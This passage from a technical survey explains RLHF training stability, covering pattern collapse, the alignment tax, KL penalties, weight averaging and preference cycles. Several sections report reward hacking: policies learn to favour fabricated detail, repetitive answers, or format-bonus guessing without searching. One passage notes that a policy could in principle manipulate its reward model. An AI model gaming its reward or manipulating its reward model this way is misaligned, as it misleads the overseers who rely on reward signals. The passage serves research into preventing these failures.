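After a collapse, engineers can go back to a checkpoint from before it, so they mostly lose time and compute. Going back helps much less with the alignment tax, which tends to build up alongside the reward. An early checkpoint that has kept most of the model's original abilities has also learned little from RLHF.

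Avoiding collapse is part of what stability means, so the open question is whether stable training also prevents the alignment tax.

### When the reward rises but the answers get worse

In the maths runs that collapsed, the reward usually fell, which made the failure easy to spot. But a learned reward can keep rising while the answers get worse. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Chinese language model on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. The training loss settled and the reward climbed, as in a healthy run. However, when people and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model, higher rewards didn't mean better answers.

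In what one study calls pattern collapse, the policy finds patterns that the reward model scores far too highly and starts using them. As training in that study went on, the distribution of rewards shifted away from the original and developed a long tail of extreme scores.

The reward model had weaknesses before PPO began. The team looked at the test cases where it disagreed most with people. One question was who the gymnast Zou Kai is. One answer correctly gave his birth year as 1988. A longer answer invented a 1981 birth date and a career, and the reward model scored it much higher. In English, the reward model gave lower scores to replies that admitted to lacking information. These are the worst cases, but PPO searches for them because they offer the most reward.

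The reward model's accuracy did little to show that PPO would go badly. After 200 training steps, the reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, yet PPO gave poor results when the team started from the 200-step version.

Three other measurements were more useful: perplexity, the KL divergence from the starting model, and the average response length. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about each token it writes. It is 2 if the policy gives every token a probability of 0.5, and about 1.1 if it gives every token 0.9. In the collapsed run, perplexity fell because the policy had come to assign very high probability to the patterns it used most. The KL divergence and the response length also changed markedly when the reward and the human ratings diverged.

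None of these measurements proves that a run is failing. Length and perplexity changed similarly early in all the team's runs, including those that stayed stable. Zheng, Dou and colleagues also found it hard to distinguish two policies of similar quality without human or GPT-4 ratings. The measurements are more useful for catching a serious failure than for choosing the best checkpoint.

### Which settings prevented pattern collapse

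The team then tried many common PPO adjustments to see which ones kept training stable. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference. Normalising the rewards and then clipping them worked better:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma_r},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation and $\delta$ is the clipping limit. With $\delta = 0.3$, training was stable for a while, but the warning measurements kept rising, which suggests that the collapse was only delayed.

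The repetitive answer from earlier, which got a reward of 6.0 because of a flaw in the reward model, helps explain why. Suppose rewards have averaged 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The repetitive answer is ten standard deviations above average, so its normalized score is 10, which clipping cuts to 0.3. The best ordinary answer, with a reward of 1.1, has a normalized score of 0.2. Clipping shrinks the repetitive answer's lead from 9.8 to 0.1, but it still scores highest, so repetitive answers keep becoming more common, only more slowly.

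A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model can stop the spread of repetitive answers. The team used a weight of 0.05. At that weight, the penalty in the example cancels a lead of 0.1 once the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write repetitive answers, because 0.05 × ln 7.4 is about 0.1. If repetitive answers began as 1% of the total, they would stop spreading at around 7%.

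Clipping makes the flaw in the reward small enough for the penalty to control. Without clipping, the penalty would be too weak to cancel a lead of 9.8. Even if every answer became repetitive, the policy would be only 100 times as likely to write repetitive answers as before, so the penalty would be only 0.23.

In the team's experiments, only a KL divergence penalty or an entropy bonus kept training stable for long. The team recommends the KL penalty because the entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings and to details of the code. Anthropic had earlier used a KL weight of 0.001, fifty times smaller than the team's, and seen no significant effect. The two weights are hard to compare, though, because the reward models may use different scales.

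The team also tried tying the importance ratios to the starting model while using the KL penalty. This extra constraint made training steadier but the final model worse.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues combined the most effective settings in a version of PPO called PPO-max. It normalises and clips rewards, adds the KL penalty, trains the value model before the policy starts to change, and keeps only a small store of old responses, which limits how out of date they get. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts about harmlessness, people preferred the resulting model's answers 62% of the time and the starting model's 5% of the time. On prompts about helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

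The team tested these settings mainly on one 7-billion-parameter model, so the exact values may not suit other models. The finding that a policy needs a limit on its total movement, not only on each update, is more likely to apply to them.

### Why training one skill can damage another

Most of a language model's weights contribute to many abilities, so an update that makes its conversation more polite also changes how it translates.

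Let $g$ be the gradient of the reward, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the reward fastest. Let $h$ be the same thing for the score on another ability. If the algorithm takes a small step of size $s$ along $g$, the other score changes by about

$$s\,(g\cdot h)$$

If $g$ and $h$ point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and both abilities improve. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the second ability gets worse.

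For example, in a model with only two weights, the reward might rise fastest in the direction (2, 1) and the translation score in the direction (−1, 1). With a step size of 0.01, each update raises the reward by about 0.05 and lowers the translation score by about 0.01. After a few dozen such updates, the drop in the translation score is easy to notice.

Training is stable in this example. The reward is correct, every step is small, and the training curve would look smooth. The translation score still falls because the objective has no term for translation, so the algorithm never computes $h$ and can't avoid directions that harm translation.

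The KL penalty helps less here than it does with pattern collapse, because the algorithm computes it only on the prompts in the training batches. If these prompts are all conversations, the penalty keeps the policy's conversations close to the starting model's, but it doesn't directly measure changes in how the policy translates text or solves physics problems.

An unstable run adds to the damage because a large update caused by an outlying reward or a faulty importance ratio moves the shared weights a long way without improving the answers. The model may then lose other abilities that depend on those weights.

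### Mixing in old data

OpenAI's team ran into the alignment tax while developing InstructGPT in 2022. Its remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates. The objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

The second term rewards the policy for predicting its old training text well, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. In the two-weight example, suppose the second term adds half of $h$ to the update. The direction changes from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5). The translation score now stays level, and the reward rises by 0.045 per step instead of 0.05.

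Real pretraining text covers far more than one ability, and a training run can revisit only a tiny part of it, but the method still helps. Zheng, Dou and colleagues tested their Chinese models on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Scores fell after training with PPO-max, the team's stable algorithm, and adding pretraining data made the drop smaller. So an algorithm stable enough to prevent pattern collapse still did not stop the model from losing some of what it had learned.

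### Averaging the weights from before and after

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the tax throughout training. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on conversations, then trained it on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main method was rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on these best responses as if they were ordinary examples. The process repeats with the updated model.

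As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions first rose and then fell, so a team that tested common sense only once, early in the run, might have concluded that training had not weakened the model.

Lin and colleagues compared several ways to reduce the loss of old abilities. They stopped training early, penalised changes to the weights, trained only a small number of added weights, and penalised changes to the model's outputs. All of these methods preserved more of the old abilities but lowered the reward.

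The best trade-off came from a very simple method, which averages the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{after}}$$

If a weight was 0.40 before training and 0.60 after, then $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.50. Engineers can try many values of $\alpha$ on a finished model without training it further. At almost any given level of reward, the method kept more of the old abilities than the alternatives did.

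Lin and colleagues suggest that averaging the weights of two networks gives a working model because the two rely on partly different features of the text. The averaged model can use both sets of features, which are less likely to fail at the same time. Averaging should work best where both tasks need similar features, as in the early layers, which handle basics such as word meaning. When the team averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. This experiment is better evidence than their proof, which uses a much simpler model than a real language network.

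The team then developed a version that splits the layers into three blocks and chooses a separate ratio for each. They applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a public model aligned with DPO, and compared the result with the original:

| Test | Zephyr-7B-β | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 | 8.10% | 9.32% |
| Reading comprehension | 37.47 | 38.93 |
| Common sense | 66.34 | 66.55 |
| Translation | 36.55 | 37.23 |

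Every score rose slightly, but without repeated runs the smaller gains could be chance. The figures also don't include Zephyr's scores from before its alignment training, so they don't show what share of the lost ability came back. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces the alignment tax without removing it.

They also tested InstructGPT's approach of mixing in pretraining data. Averaging did better on two of three benchmarks, even when they used four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data. A likely reason is that the replayed text covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining set.

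### Fixing the reward or rehearsing old answers

In *Stabilizing RLHF Through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023), Peng, Song and colleagues at Tencent looked for the causes of forgetting in a much larger model, with 176 billion parameters. They trained it for 100 PPO steps and tested it on 2,623 new prompts and on a "forget set" of 1,704 examples from the earlier fine-tuning stage that the model already handled well. GPT-4 compared each new answer with the fine-tuned model's answer.

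The researchers first blamed uneven reward scores. Their preference data covered 61 kinds of task, and the reward model scored some kinds much higher than others. Answers to programming requests, for instance, tended to score higher than answers to ordinary questions. This gap does not show which answer to a given question is better, but it can lead the policy to write ordinary answers in the style of programming answers.

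They therefore replaced the reward model with an "advantage model", which estimates how much better a response is than the expected response to the same prompt. Its training also discourages scores above 2.5 or below −2.5, so no kind of task can dominate just because its scores are larger.

The second remedy, selective rehearsal, is closer to mixing in old data. It groups the training prompts by meaning, so that each group roughly represents a different skill, and keeps the initial policy's highest-scoring responses from each group. During PPO, the policy also trains on these saved responses with a small weight of 0.01. The responses come from every group because the highest scores overall might come from only a few skills.

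The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged better or worse than the fine-tuned model's, with ties making up the rest.

| Training method | New prompts: better / worse | Forget set: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 12.7% / 12.6% | 16.9% / 29.3% |
| Advantage model | 14.9% / 10.4% | 9.7% / 8.4% |
| Advantage model and rehearsal | 15.8% / 9.8% | 10.3% / 8.0% |

The advantage model accounted for most of the improvement, cutting losses on the forget set from 29.3% to 8.4%. Adding rehearsal removed only another 0.5 points, or about eight answers out of 1,704. Rehearsal might have helped more with the ordinary reward model, where there was much more forgetting to prevent, but Peng and colleagues didn't report that combination.

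This is the best evidence among these studies that stability can reduce forgetting. With the ordinary reward model, GPT-4's ratings fell during training while the reward rose, the same failure that the Fudan team called pattern collapse. Fixing the reward scores stopped that failure and most of the forgetting. However, the forget set contains the kind of requests that the model learned to answer during fine-tuning. These requests are closer to the rewarded behaviour than translation or exam questions are, so the result may not extend to less similar abilities.

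### Rufus-Air, a recent case

These studies used models from 2023, when RLHF was often the only reinforcement learning a model received. Today it may come after several stages with verifiable rewards, so a model has more skills to lose. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes such a recipe from Amazon, for a model that has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. After fine-tuning, the model goes through reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, then on general tool use, software tasks and web search, and RLHF comes last.

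The team put RLHF last because its reward is the easiest to exploit, and this order gives the policy less time to exploit it. The paper acknowledges that the order doesn't protect earlier skills, because every later stage changes the same weights.

Some earlier stages had already produced mild versions of pattern collapse. In web search, the team gave a small bonus for putting the final answer in the right format, and the policy learned to earn it by guessing without searching. In instruction following, the team tried rewarding optional as well as required content, and the policy wrote long, repetitive answers that covered as many points as possible. In both cases the team fixed the reward without changing the algorithm.

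For RLHF, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters scored five responses to each prompt, and GRPO updated the policy. A penalty reduced positive scores for overlong responses. The team tested the model on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts where another language model compares its answers with those of an early GPT-4. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

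The other skills the team tracked barely changed. The score on a test of instruction following rose from 80.0 to 80.7, while the score on one set of competition maths problems fell from 85.0 to 83.75 and the score on another stayed at 90.0. The alignment tax was close to zero on these tests.

In early failed attempts, the team used every prompt from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the model became noticeably worse at other skills, especially coding and instruction following. They then removed every conversation with a missing, empty or otherwise broken response, which cut the set from 112,052 to 75,815. The paper doesn't report how much worse the model became.

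This result is slightly strange because training used only the prompts, not the recorded responses. Perhaps the prompts from broken conversations were poor, and the reward model had no sensible basis for scoring the answers. GRPO would then magnify meaningless differences between the scores when dividing by their standard deviation, as in the earlier example.

A different Rufus-Air experiment supports the second part of this explanation. In the web search stage, where a language model gave somewhat inconsistent scores, the team trained one run with the division and one without. The run without it did better at every matched test, with held-out scores of 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it.

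Two other sets of prompts failed in RLHF. Responses to HelpSteer3, a more varied public collection, were hard for the reward model to score consistently, and the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts from the instruction-following and tool-use stages were unsuitable because the reward model couldn't tell whether a response had met complicated requirements. More varied prompts therefore don't help if the reward model can't judge the responses.

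The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29 of the RLHF run but did not state a rule for choosing it. During training, they tracked the reward model's score on Arena-Hard prompts every five steps. If these scores influenced the choice, the final Arena-Hard results may be slightly inflated. In the coding stage, the team kept the checkpoint from step 33, where the score on a coding benchmark peaked.

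### Did the earlier skills survive?

The Rufus-Air results let readers compare several skills right after their own training stage with the same skills in the final model. The last column counts the stages in between, including RLHF.

| Skill and test | After its own stage | Final model | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 73.5 | 75.6 | 6 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 87.4 | 86.7 | 6 |
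| Exact instructions (IFBench) | 77.8 | 76.9 | 4 |
| Long conversations (Multi-challenge) | 55.8 | 65.8 | 4 |
| Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | 42.8 | 45.3 | 3 |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 40.2 | 42.7 | 2 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 65.6 | 2 |
| Web research (Seal-0) | 54.0 | 51.4 | 1 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 37.2 | 37.1 | 1 |

The model kept most of its skills, and some improved a lot. The ten-point gain on long conversations came after the training stage for that skill had ended, so later training can strengthen an older skill as well as damage it. Here, the gradients for the older and newer skills pointed in broadly the same direction.

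The clearest loss was in software repair. The software stage raised the score from 65.6 to 67.8, but by the end of training it was back at 65.6. The web search stage and RLHF both came after the software stage, and the team didn't test software repair between them, so either could have caused the drop. On Seal-0, only RLHF took place between the two tests, so it is the likely cause of the 2.6-point fall, though the fall could well be chance.

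Chance matters because these scores are noisy. Chang and colleagues tested one checkpoint twice on GPQA and got 71.1 and 73.4. Two tests of another checkpoint on AIME 2025 differed by 4.6 points, which is more than most of the falls in the table.

The table can also hide temporary losses. GPQA was 73.5 after the reasoning stage, 67.9 after the coding stage and 76.4 after the tool-use stage. The 5.6-point fall is larger than the gap between the repeated GPQA tests, so the coding stage may well have damaged scientific reasoning before later stages repaired it. Comparing only the 73.5 with the final 75.6 would show a gain of about two points.

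### Forgetting in smooth runs

Models can also lose abilities during smooth runs, so instability doesn't cause all regression. Rejection sampling avoids most of the causes of instability described earlier because it has no value model, importance ratios or negative advantages. Lin and colleagues still saw translation and reading comprehension fall as the reward rose when they used it. PPO-max stayed stable for thousands of steps and still lowered exam scores. Rufus-Air's trial with HelpSteer3 damaged scientific reasoning while the reward was slowly improving.

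The first claim for stable training, that it prevents regression, is therefore only partly right. Stability prevents collapse and the forgetting that comes from badly scaled rewards and other faulty updates. Such updates caused most of the forgetting in the Tencent experiment. Stability doesn't prevent the forgetting that comes from correctly following a narrow reward, because that happens even when the training process works properly.

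Rufus-Air's final RLHF run shows that a model can also keep nearly all of its earlier abilities through a smooth run, although stability may not be the only reason. The run was short, with only about 60 updates by iteration 29. At 768 prompts per iteration, the policy had seen less than a third of the available prompts by then. A longer run might have raised the reward further and caused more forgetting.

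To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare smooth and rough runs that start from the same model and reach the same reward, and then test skills that the reward doesn't measure. None of these four studies did that, so a smooth reward curve is still weak evidence that a model has kept its other abilities.

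## Why does training sometimes swing back and forth?

Some runs swing back and forth instead of improving steadily or collapsing. Answers get longer for a few hundred steps, then shorter, then longer again, or a test score repeatedly rises and falls by several points. These swings can come from update steps that are too large, a KL penalty that adjusts too late, a reward model that changes during the run, or circular human preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The cause matters because a smaller learning rate can stop swings caused by oversized steps but not those caused by circular preferences.

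### Steps that are too large

Consider a model with a single weight $w$ and a reward that peaks at $w^*$:

$$r(w) = -\frac{k}{2}\,(w-w^*)^2$$

The curvature $k$ sets how sharply the reward falls on either side of the peak. The gradient is $-k(w-w^*)$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ always multiplies the error $e = w-w^*$ by the same factor:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\eta k)\,e_t$$

When $k=1$, a learning rate of 0.5 halves the error at each step, and the weight never crosses the peak. With a rate of 1.5, the factor is −0.5, so an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125. The weight jumps over the peak every time but lands closer to it. With a rate of 2.1, the factor is −1.1, so the errors are 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.33. After 25 steps, the error is almost 11 times its starting size.

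Milder swings don't always show up in the reward curve. With a learning rate of 1.5, the reward climbs smoothly from −0.5 to −0.125 to −0.03 while the weight swings from side to side.

A language model has billions of weights, and its loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. If the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a learning rate of 1.5 makes the weights swing back and forth in the steep direction, while the error in the flat direction takes 46 steps to halve. Raising the learning rate above 2 would speed up progress in the flat direction but make the swings in the steep one grow. Capping the size of the gradient can stop this growth, but the swings then continue at a fixed size.

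*S2T-RLHF* tests larger steps with a preference reward by running the first 500 PPO updates at learning rates of 5, 8 and 10 millionths, compared with its usual 3 millionths. Entropy fluctuated more as the learning rate rose. This fits the one-weight model, but larger steps also amplify random noise in the gradient, and the training curves can't separate the two effects.

### A penalty that adjusts too late

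Many teams fix the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty for the whole run, but some adjust it as training goes on. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on human comparisons of story continuations and summaries. With a fixed $\beta$, runs that differed only in their seed sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, the team therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

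$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

If the policy has moved too far, $\beta$ grows and the penalty pulls the policy back. Clipping limits the change in $\beta$ to 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

The weakness of this design is that $\beta$ stops changing when the KL divergence reaches its target, even if $\beta$ is wrong. Suppose the target is 8 and $\beta$ starts at 0.10, the right value in the long run. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so the KL divergence is 0 and the controller cuts $\beta$ by 2% at every update. If the policy takes 50 updates to reach a KL divergence of 6.4, $\beta$ has fallen to 0.036 by then. When the KL divergence reaches 8, the penalty is only about a third as strong as it should be, so the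 policy keeps moving away from the starting model.

The controller now raises $\beta$, but it needs about 50 updates at its maximum rate to get back to 0.10. The KL divergence is still above 8 at that point, so $\beta$ keeps rising. By the time the KL divergence returns to 8, the penalty is too strong and pushes it below the target.

The faster the policy responds to a change in $\beta$, the sooner these swings die out. Lowering the 0.1 in the formula reduces the overshoot, but the controller then takes longer to correct a bad $\beta$.

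A PPO run in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) resembles the first half of such a swing. It used a reward model and an adaptive controller with a starting $\beta$ of 0.05. The reward rose, then began to drop partway through because the policy had moved so far that the KL penalty outweighed the reward. The run shows the harm of correcting late, though a single drop isn't an oscillation.

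Controllers can also use other signals. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts its penalty according to the sign of the training reward, which comes from comparing two versions of a teacher model instead of from human preferences. It needs a controller because no single penalty weight suits every pair of teacher and student. The delay remains, though, because the policy still takes time to respond.

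### A reward model that keeps changing

In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues also retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the comparisons they had collected so far. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses stop resembling those it was trained on, and retraining it on new comparisons can correct this. On one summarization task, people preferred the policy trained this way to one trained with a fixed reward model 71% of the time. On the simpler task of continuing a story in a given style, retraining made little difference.

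But retraining the reward model also changes what the policy is trained towards. Suppose people like answers of about 200 words best, and the first reward model is trained only on comparisons between answers of 50 to 150 words. The longer answer usually won, so the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers and the policy moves to 400 words. In the next comparisons, between answers of 300 to 500 words, the shorter one usually wins. A reward model trained only on these comparisons gives higher scores to shorter answers, so the policy moves to 80 words, and the next round reverses the direction again. If the team keeps the old comparisons, the reward model can learn that quality peaks near 200 words, and the swings should die out.

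*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a worse outcome, called alignment collapse. As in pattern collapse, the policy moves towards responses that the reward model scores above their real quality. By the time retraining corrects this error, the policy has moved on to other overrated responses, so it drifts from one error to the next instead of swinging around the best answer.

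Their theory treats training as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then adapts to the policy's responses. A policy that planned ahead would consider how each response changes the reward model's later scores. Ordinary RLHF ignores this effect. The remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds a term for it. In a simplified form, FPO replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r - \gamma\,(r-U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$$

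where $U$ is the true utility, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and the last factor measures how easily training changes the reward model's score for this response. For example, suppose the reward model gives a repetitive answer 6.0 when its true utility is 1.0, and correctly gives an honest answer 4.5. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the last factor is 4, the repetitive answer's reward drops to 4.0, and the honest answer wins.

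The simplification saves computation and avoids a possible problem with the full term. The full term gives higher reward to responses that would raise the reward model's scores in general, which could in principle encourage a policy to manipulate the reward model. The simplified term includes only the effect on the response's own score, so it always lowers the reward of an overrated response.

In practice, nobody knows $U$, so Gauthier and colleagues also tested a "lookahead" version, which estimates the error from how scores changed in the last retraining. If a response's score fell from 6.0 to 5.2, the reward model was probably overrating it, so the correction lowers its reward further.

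The first test of FPO was a simulation in which the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space and the true utility peaked at one location. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent samples. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training approached the peak and then drifted away, while FPO, which used the true utility, reached it. The result held across five seeds.

Simpler changes also helped. A larger reward model largely removed the problem without FPO. Keeping every past sample brought ordinary training close to the peak, but increasing the memory from 1 sample to 500 didn't reliably help. This fits the answer-length example, where the swings continue only because the reward model loses its old comparisons.

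One plot from the simulation compressed the ten dimensions into two, and the policy's path seemed to oscillate even though the true utility did not. This can happen because utility in the simulation depends only on the distance from the peak, so a policy that circled the peak at a constant distance would swing from side to side on the plot without getting better or worse.

The team also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds, using a frozen copy of the same model as a stand-in for human judges. Another language model then compared answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness. It preferred FPO with access to the stand-in's judgments 440 times and ordinary RLHF 256 times, with 121 ties. The lookahead version beat ordinary RLHF by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The lookahead result is the fairer test because a real team can't consult the true utility, but the advantage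 was small and came from a single training run. The experiment didn't measure swings between rounds, so it provides little evidence about whether FPO would stop them.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Sometimes there is no best answer for the policy to settle on. Suppose a prompt has a brief, a detailed and a friendly answer. A third of people rank them brief, detailed, friendly. Another third rank them detailed, friendly, brief, and the rest rank them friendly, brief, detailed. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer brief to detailed, two thirds detailed to friendly, and two thirds friendly to brief. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same proportions.

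If each update moves the policy to whichever style of answer beats its current one, a policy that gives brief answers switches to friendly ones, then to detailed ones, and in the third round back to brief ones. Yet every round looks like clear progress, because each new policy beats the previous one 67% of the time.

A fixed reward model can't cause this cycle, because it gives each answer one score, and scores always rank answers from best to worst. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this imposes a consistent order that people's preferences may not have.

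Retraining the reward model can bring the cycle back. When the policy writes mostly brief answers, most comparisons involve a brief answer. Friendly answers win most of their comparisons, so they get the highest score. Once the policy has become friendly, the retrained reward model gives detailed answers the highest score instead. Munos and colleagues show that, in general, a reward model's scores depend on the policy that wrote its training data. They propose a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. It can represent circular preferences, and a team can keep adding to its training data instead of starting again each round.

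### The average policy and the last policy

A mixture of answers can be stable even when no single answer is. A policy that gives each of the three answers a third of the time wins exactly 50% of comparisons against any other policy. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, which here means that no other policy can beat it more than half the time.

The cycling policy reaches this mixture on average, because it spends a third of its rounds on each answer. But at any step, it gives only one kind of answer, and some other policy beats it 67% of the time. Game theorists therefore distinguish average-iterate convergence, in which the mixture of all policies so far approaches the equilibrium, from last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy approaches it.

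Teams usually want to release the last policy. To use the average policy instead, they would have to store every version and pick one at random for each response. Averaging weights, as Lin and colleagues did to reduce the alignment tax, isn't equivalent, because a model with weights halfway between those of a brief model and a friendly one won't necessarily be brief half the time.

Taking smaller steps doesn't solve the problem either. A standard gradual method, multiplicative weights, updates the policy by

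$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big)$$

where $P(y\succ\pi_t)$ is the chance that answer $y$ beats an answer from the current policy. Suppose the policy is brief 50% of the time, detailed 25% and friendly 25%. The three answers then have win rates of 50%, 45.8% and 54.2%. With $\eta=3$, the new shares are 49.8%, 22.0% and 28.2%. Friendly answers gain at the expense of detailed ones, and the KL divergence between the equal mixture and the policy grows from 0.057 to 0.061. Under this rule the divergence never shrinks, so the policy spirals outwards. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, show that two preference-training methods built on the rule, iterative IPO and SPPO, fail to settle in this way, although their averages converge.

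A KL penalty can dampen the spiral by pulling the policy towards the starting model. In Nash-MD, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the starting model. They prove that, after $T$ updates with penalty weight $\tau$, the last policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

After 1,000 updates, this limit is about 0.008 with a penalty weight of 1, and 0.8 with a weight of 0.1. A stronger penalty makes the limit fall faster, but *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that it also moves the equilibrium. For example, if the starting model gives brief answers most often, the policy might settle at 60% brief, 20% detailed and 20% friendly. A policy that always gave friendly answers would beat it 57% of the time.

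COMAL avoids this trade-off by letting the policy settle under the penalty, making the result the new reference point, and repeating. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the last policy then approaches the original equilibrium if each stage settles exactly. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game without solving a separate game at each stage. Its error shrinks by a constant factor with each update, but every update requires two iterations.

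EGPO's guarantee assumes that training can change each response's probability separately, but in a neural network, changing one changes others too. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to practice by proving a last-iterate guarantee for a method called Online IPO when the probabilities depend on shared parameters.

Experiments on language models give these methods some support. In a summarization test by Munos and colleagues, with a language model as judge, the best version of Nash-MD beat a policy trained only against itself 59% of the time. In two settings of another method they tested, an average of past policies beat the last policy 66% and 48% of the time. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 42 rounds, and COMAL won more than half of its comparisons with older methods.

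None of these results shows that circular preferences caused the differences. Whether people really have such preferences is an old research question, so it's hard to say how many swings in real training they explain.

### Measuring swings with a preference reward

*S2T-RLHF* tries to smooth training by changing how the algorithm uses the reward. It divides the reward model's single score among the sentences of a response, then among the tokens of each sentence. The team measured stability with three seeds, early in training (steps 0 to 1,000) and late (steps 5,000 to 6,000):

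| Average measurement | Early: single score | Early: divided score | Late: single score | Late: divided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-to-step change in the PPO objective | 0.0113 | 0.0010 | 0.0111 | 0.0072 |
| Variance of rewards within a test batch | 0.107 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 0.0052 | 0.0084 |
| Variance of entropy over time | 3.12 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.85 |

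The reduction in step-to-step change was roughly tenfold early in training but only 35% later. Most of the early improvement came from dividing the score among sentences, which cut the change to 0.0013 without any division among tokens.

The variance of rewards more than doubled early on and nearly doubled later. The paper argues that this reflects how much scores differ between responses, not how unstable the updates are. That seems right, because the variance is measured across responses at one point in training, and a policy's scores could vary widely without the policy swinging back and forth. But the increase also means that the quality of the answers became less even, by the reward model's scores.

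The measure of step-to-step change also has a weakness, because it gives the same result for an objective that goes 1, 2, 3, 4 as for one that goes 1, 2, 1, 2, although only the second swings. The reported spreads suggest that most steps changed the objective very little and a few changed it a lot. The experiment is therefore better evidence of fewer sudden jumps than of less oscillation. The smoother training didn't seem to hurt quality, since a separate reward model preferred the new method's answers 51% of the time and ordinary RLHF's 40% of the time.

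### When do swings matter?

Oscillation matters most when the quality of the answers swings, because the quality of the final model then depends on when the team stops training. If a test score goes from 60 to 66 and back every 200 steps, stopping at step 1,100 instead of step 1,000 could change the result by six points. Training longer doesn't help, because the score will keep swinging.

Engineers can save many checkpoints and choose the best, but this works only for qualities they test. The checkpoint with the most helpful answers may come when accuracy is low. Choosing the highest score also favours lucky measurements. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average.

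Other swings are harmless noise. If the rewards of individual responses have a standard deviation of 1, the average over a batch of 512 will vary by about 0.04 even if the policy doesn't change. Some batches also contain harder prompts, which lowers their average reward. Testing the same checkpoint repeatedly shows how large a swing chance alone can produce.

To detect a preference cycle, engineers also need to compare each new policy with versions from several rounds earlier, because every policy in a cycle beats the one just before it. In the example of brief, detailed and friendly answers, the policy beats its predecessor 67% of the time but loses 67% of the time to the version from two rounds before.

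## Does stability make the result of a training recipe predictable?

Developing a training recipe means choosing settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the KL penalty. Testing every option in a full-length run is too expensive, so teams usually compare options in short runs and use the winner in a long one. This works only if short runs predict how long ones will turn out, and if the results of two options differ by more than the results of two runs of the same option.

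Stability could make a recipe's results easier to predict and to compare with another recipe's. Nobody can forecast a long run from a short one if the long one may collapse without warning, and a few collapsed runs can hide the difference between two recipes. Stable runs could still be unpredictable, though, if each levelled off at a different score.

### Fitting a curve to the first half of a run

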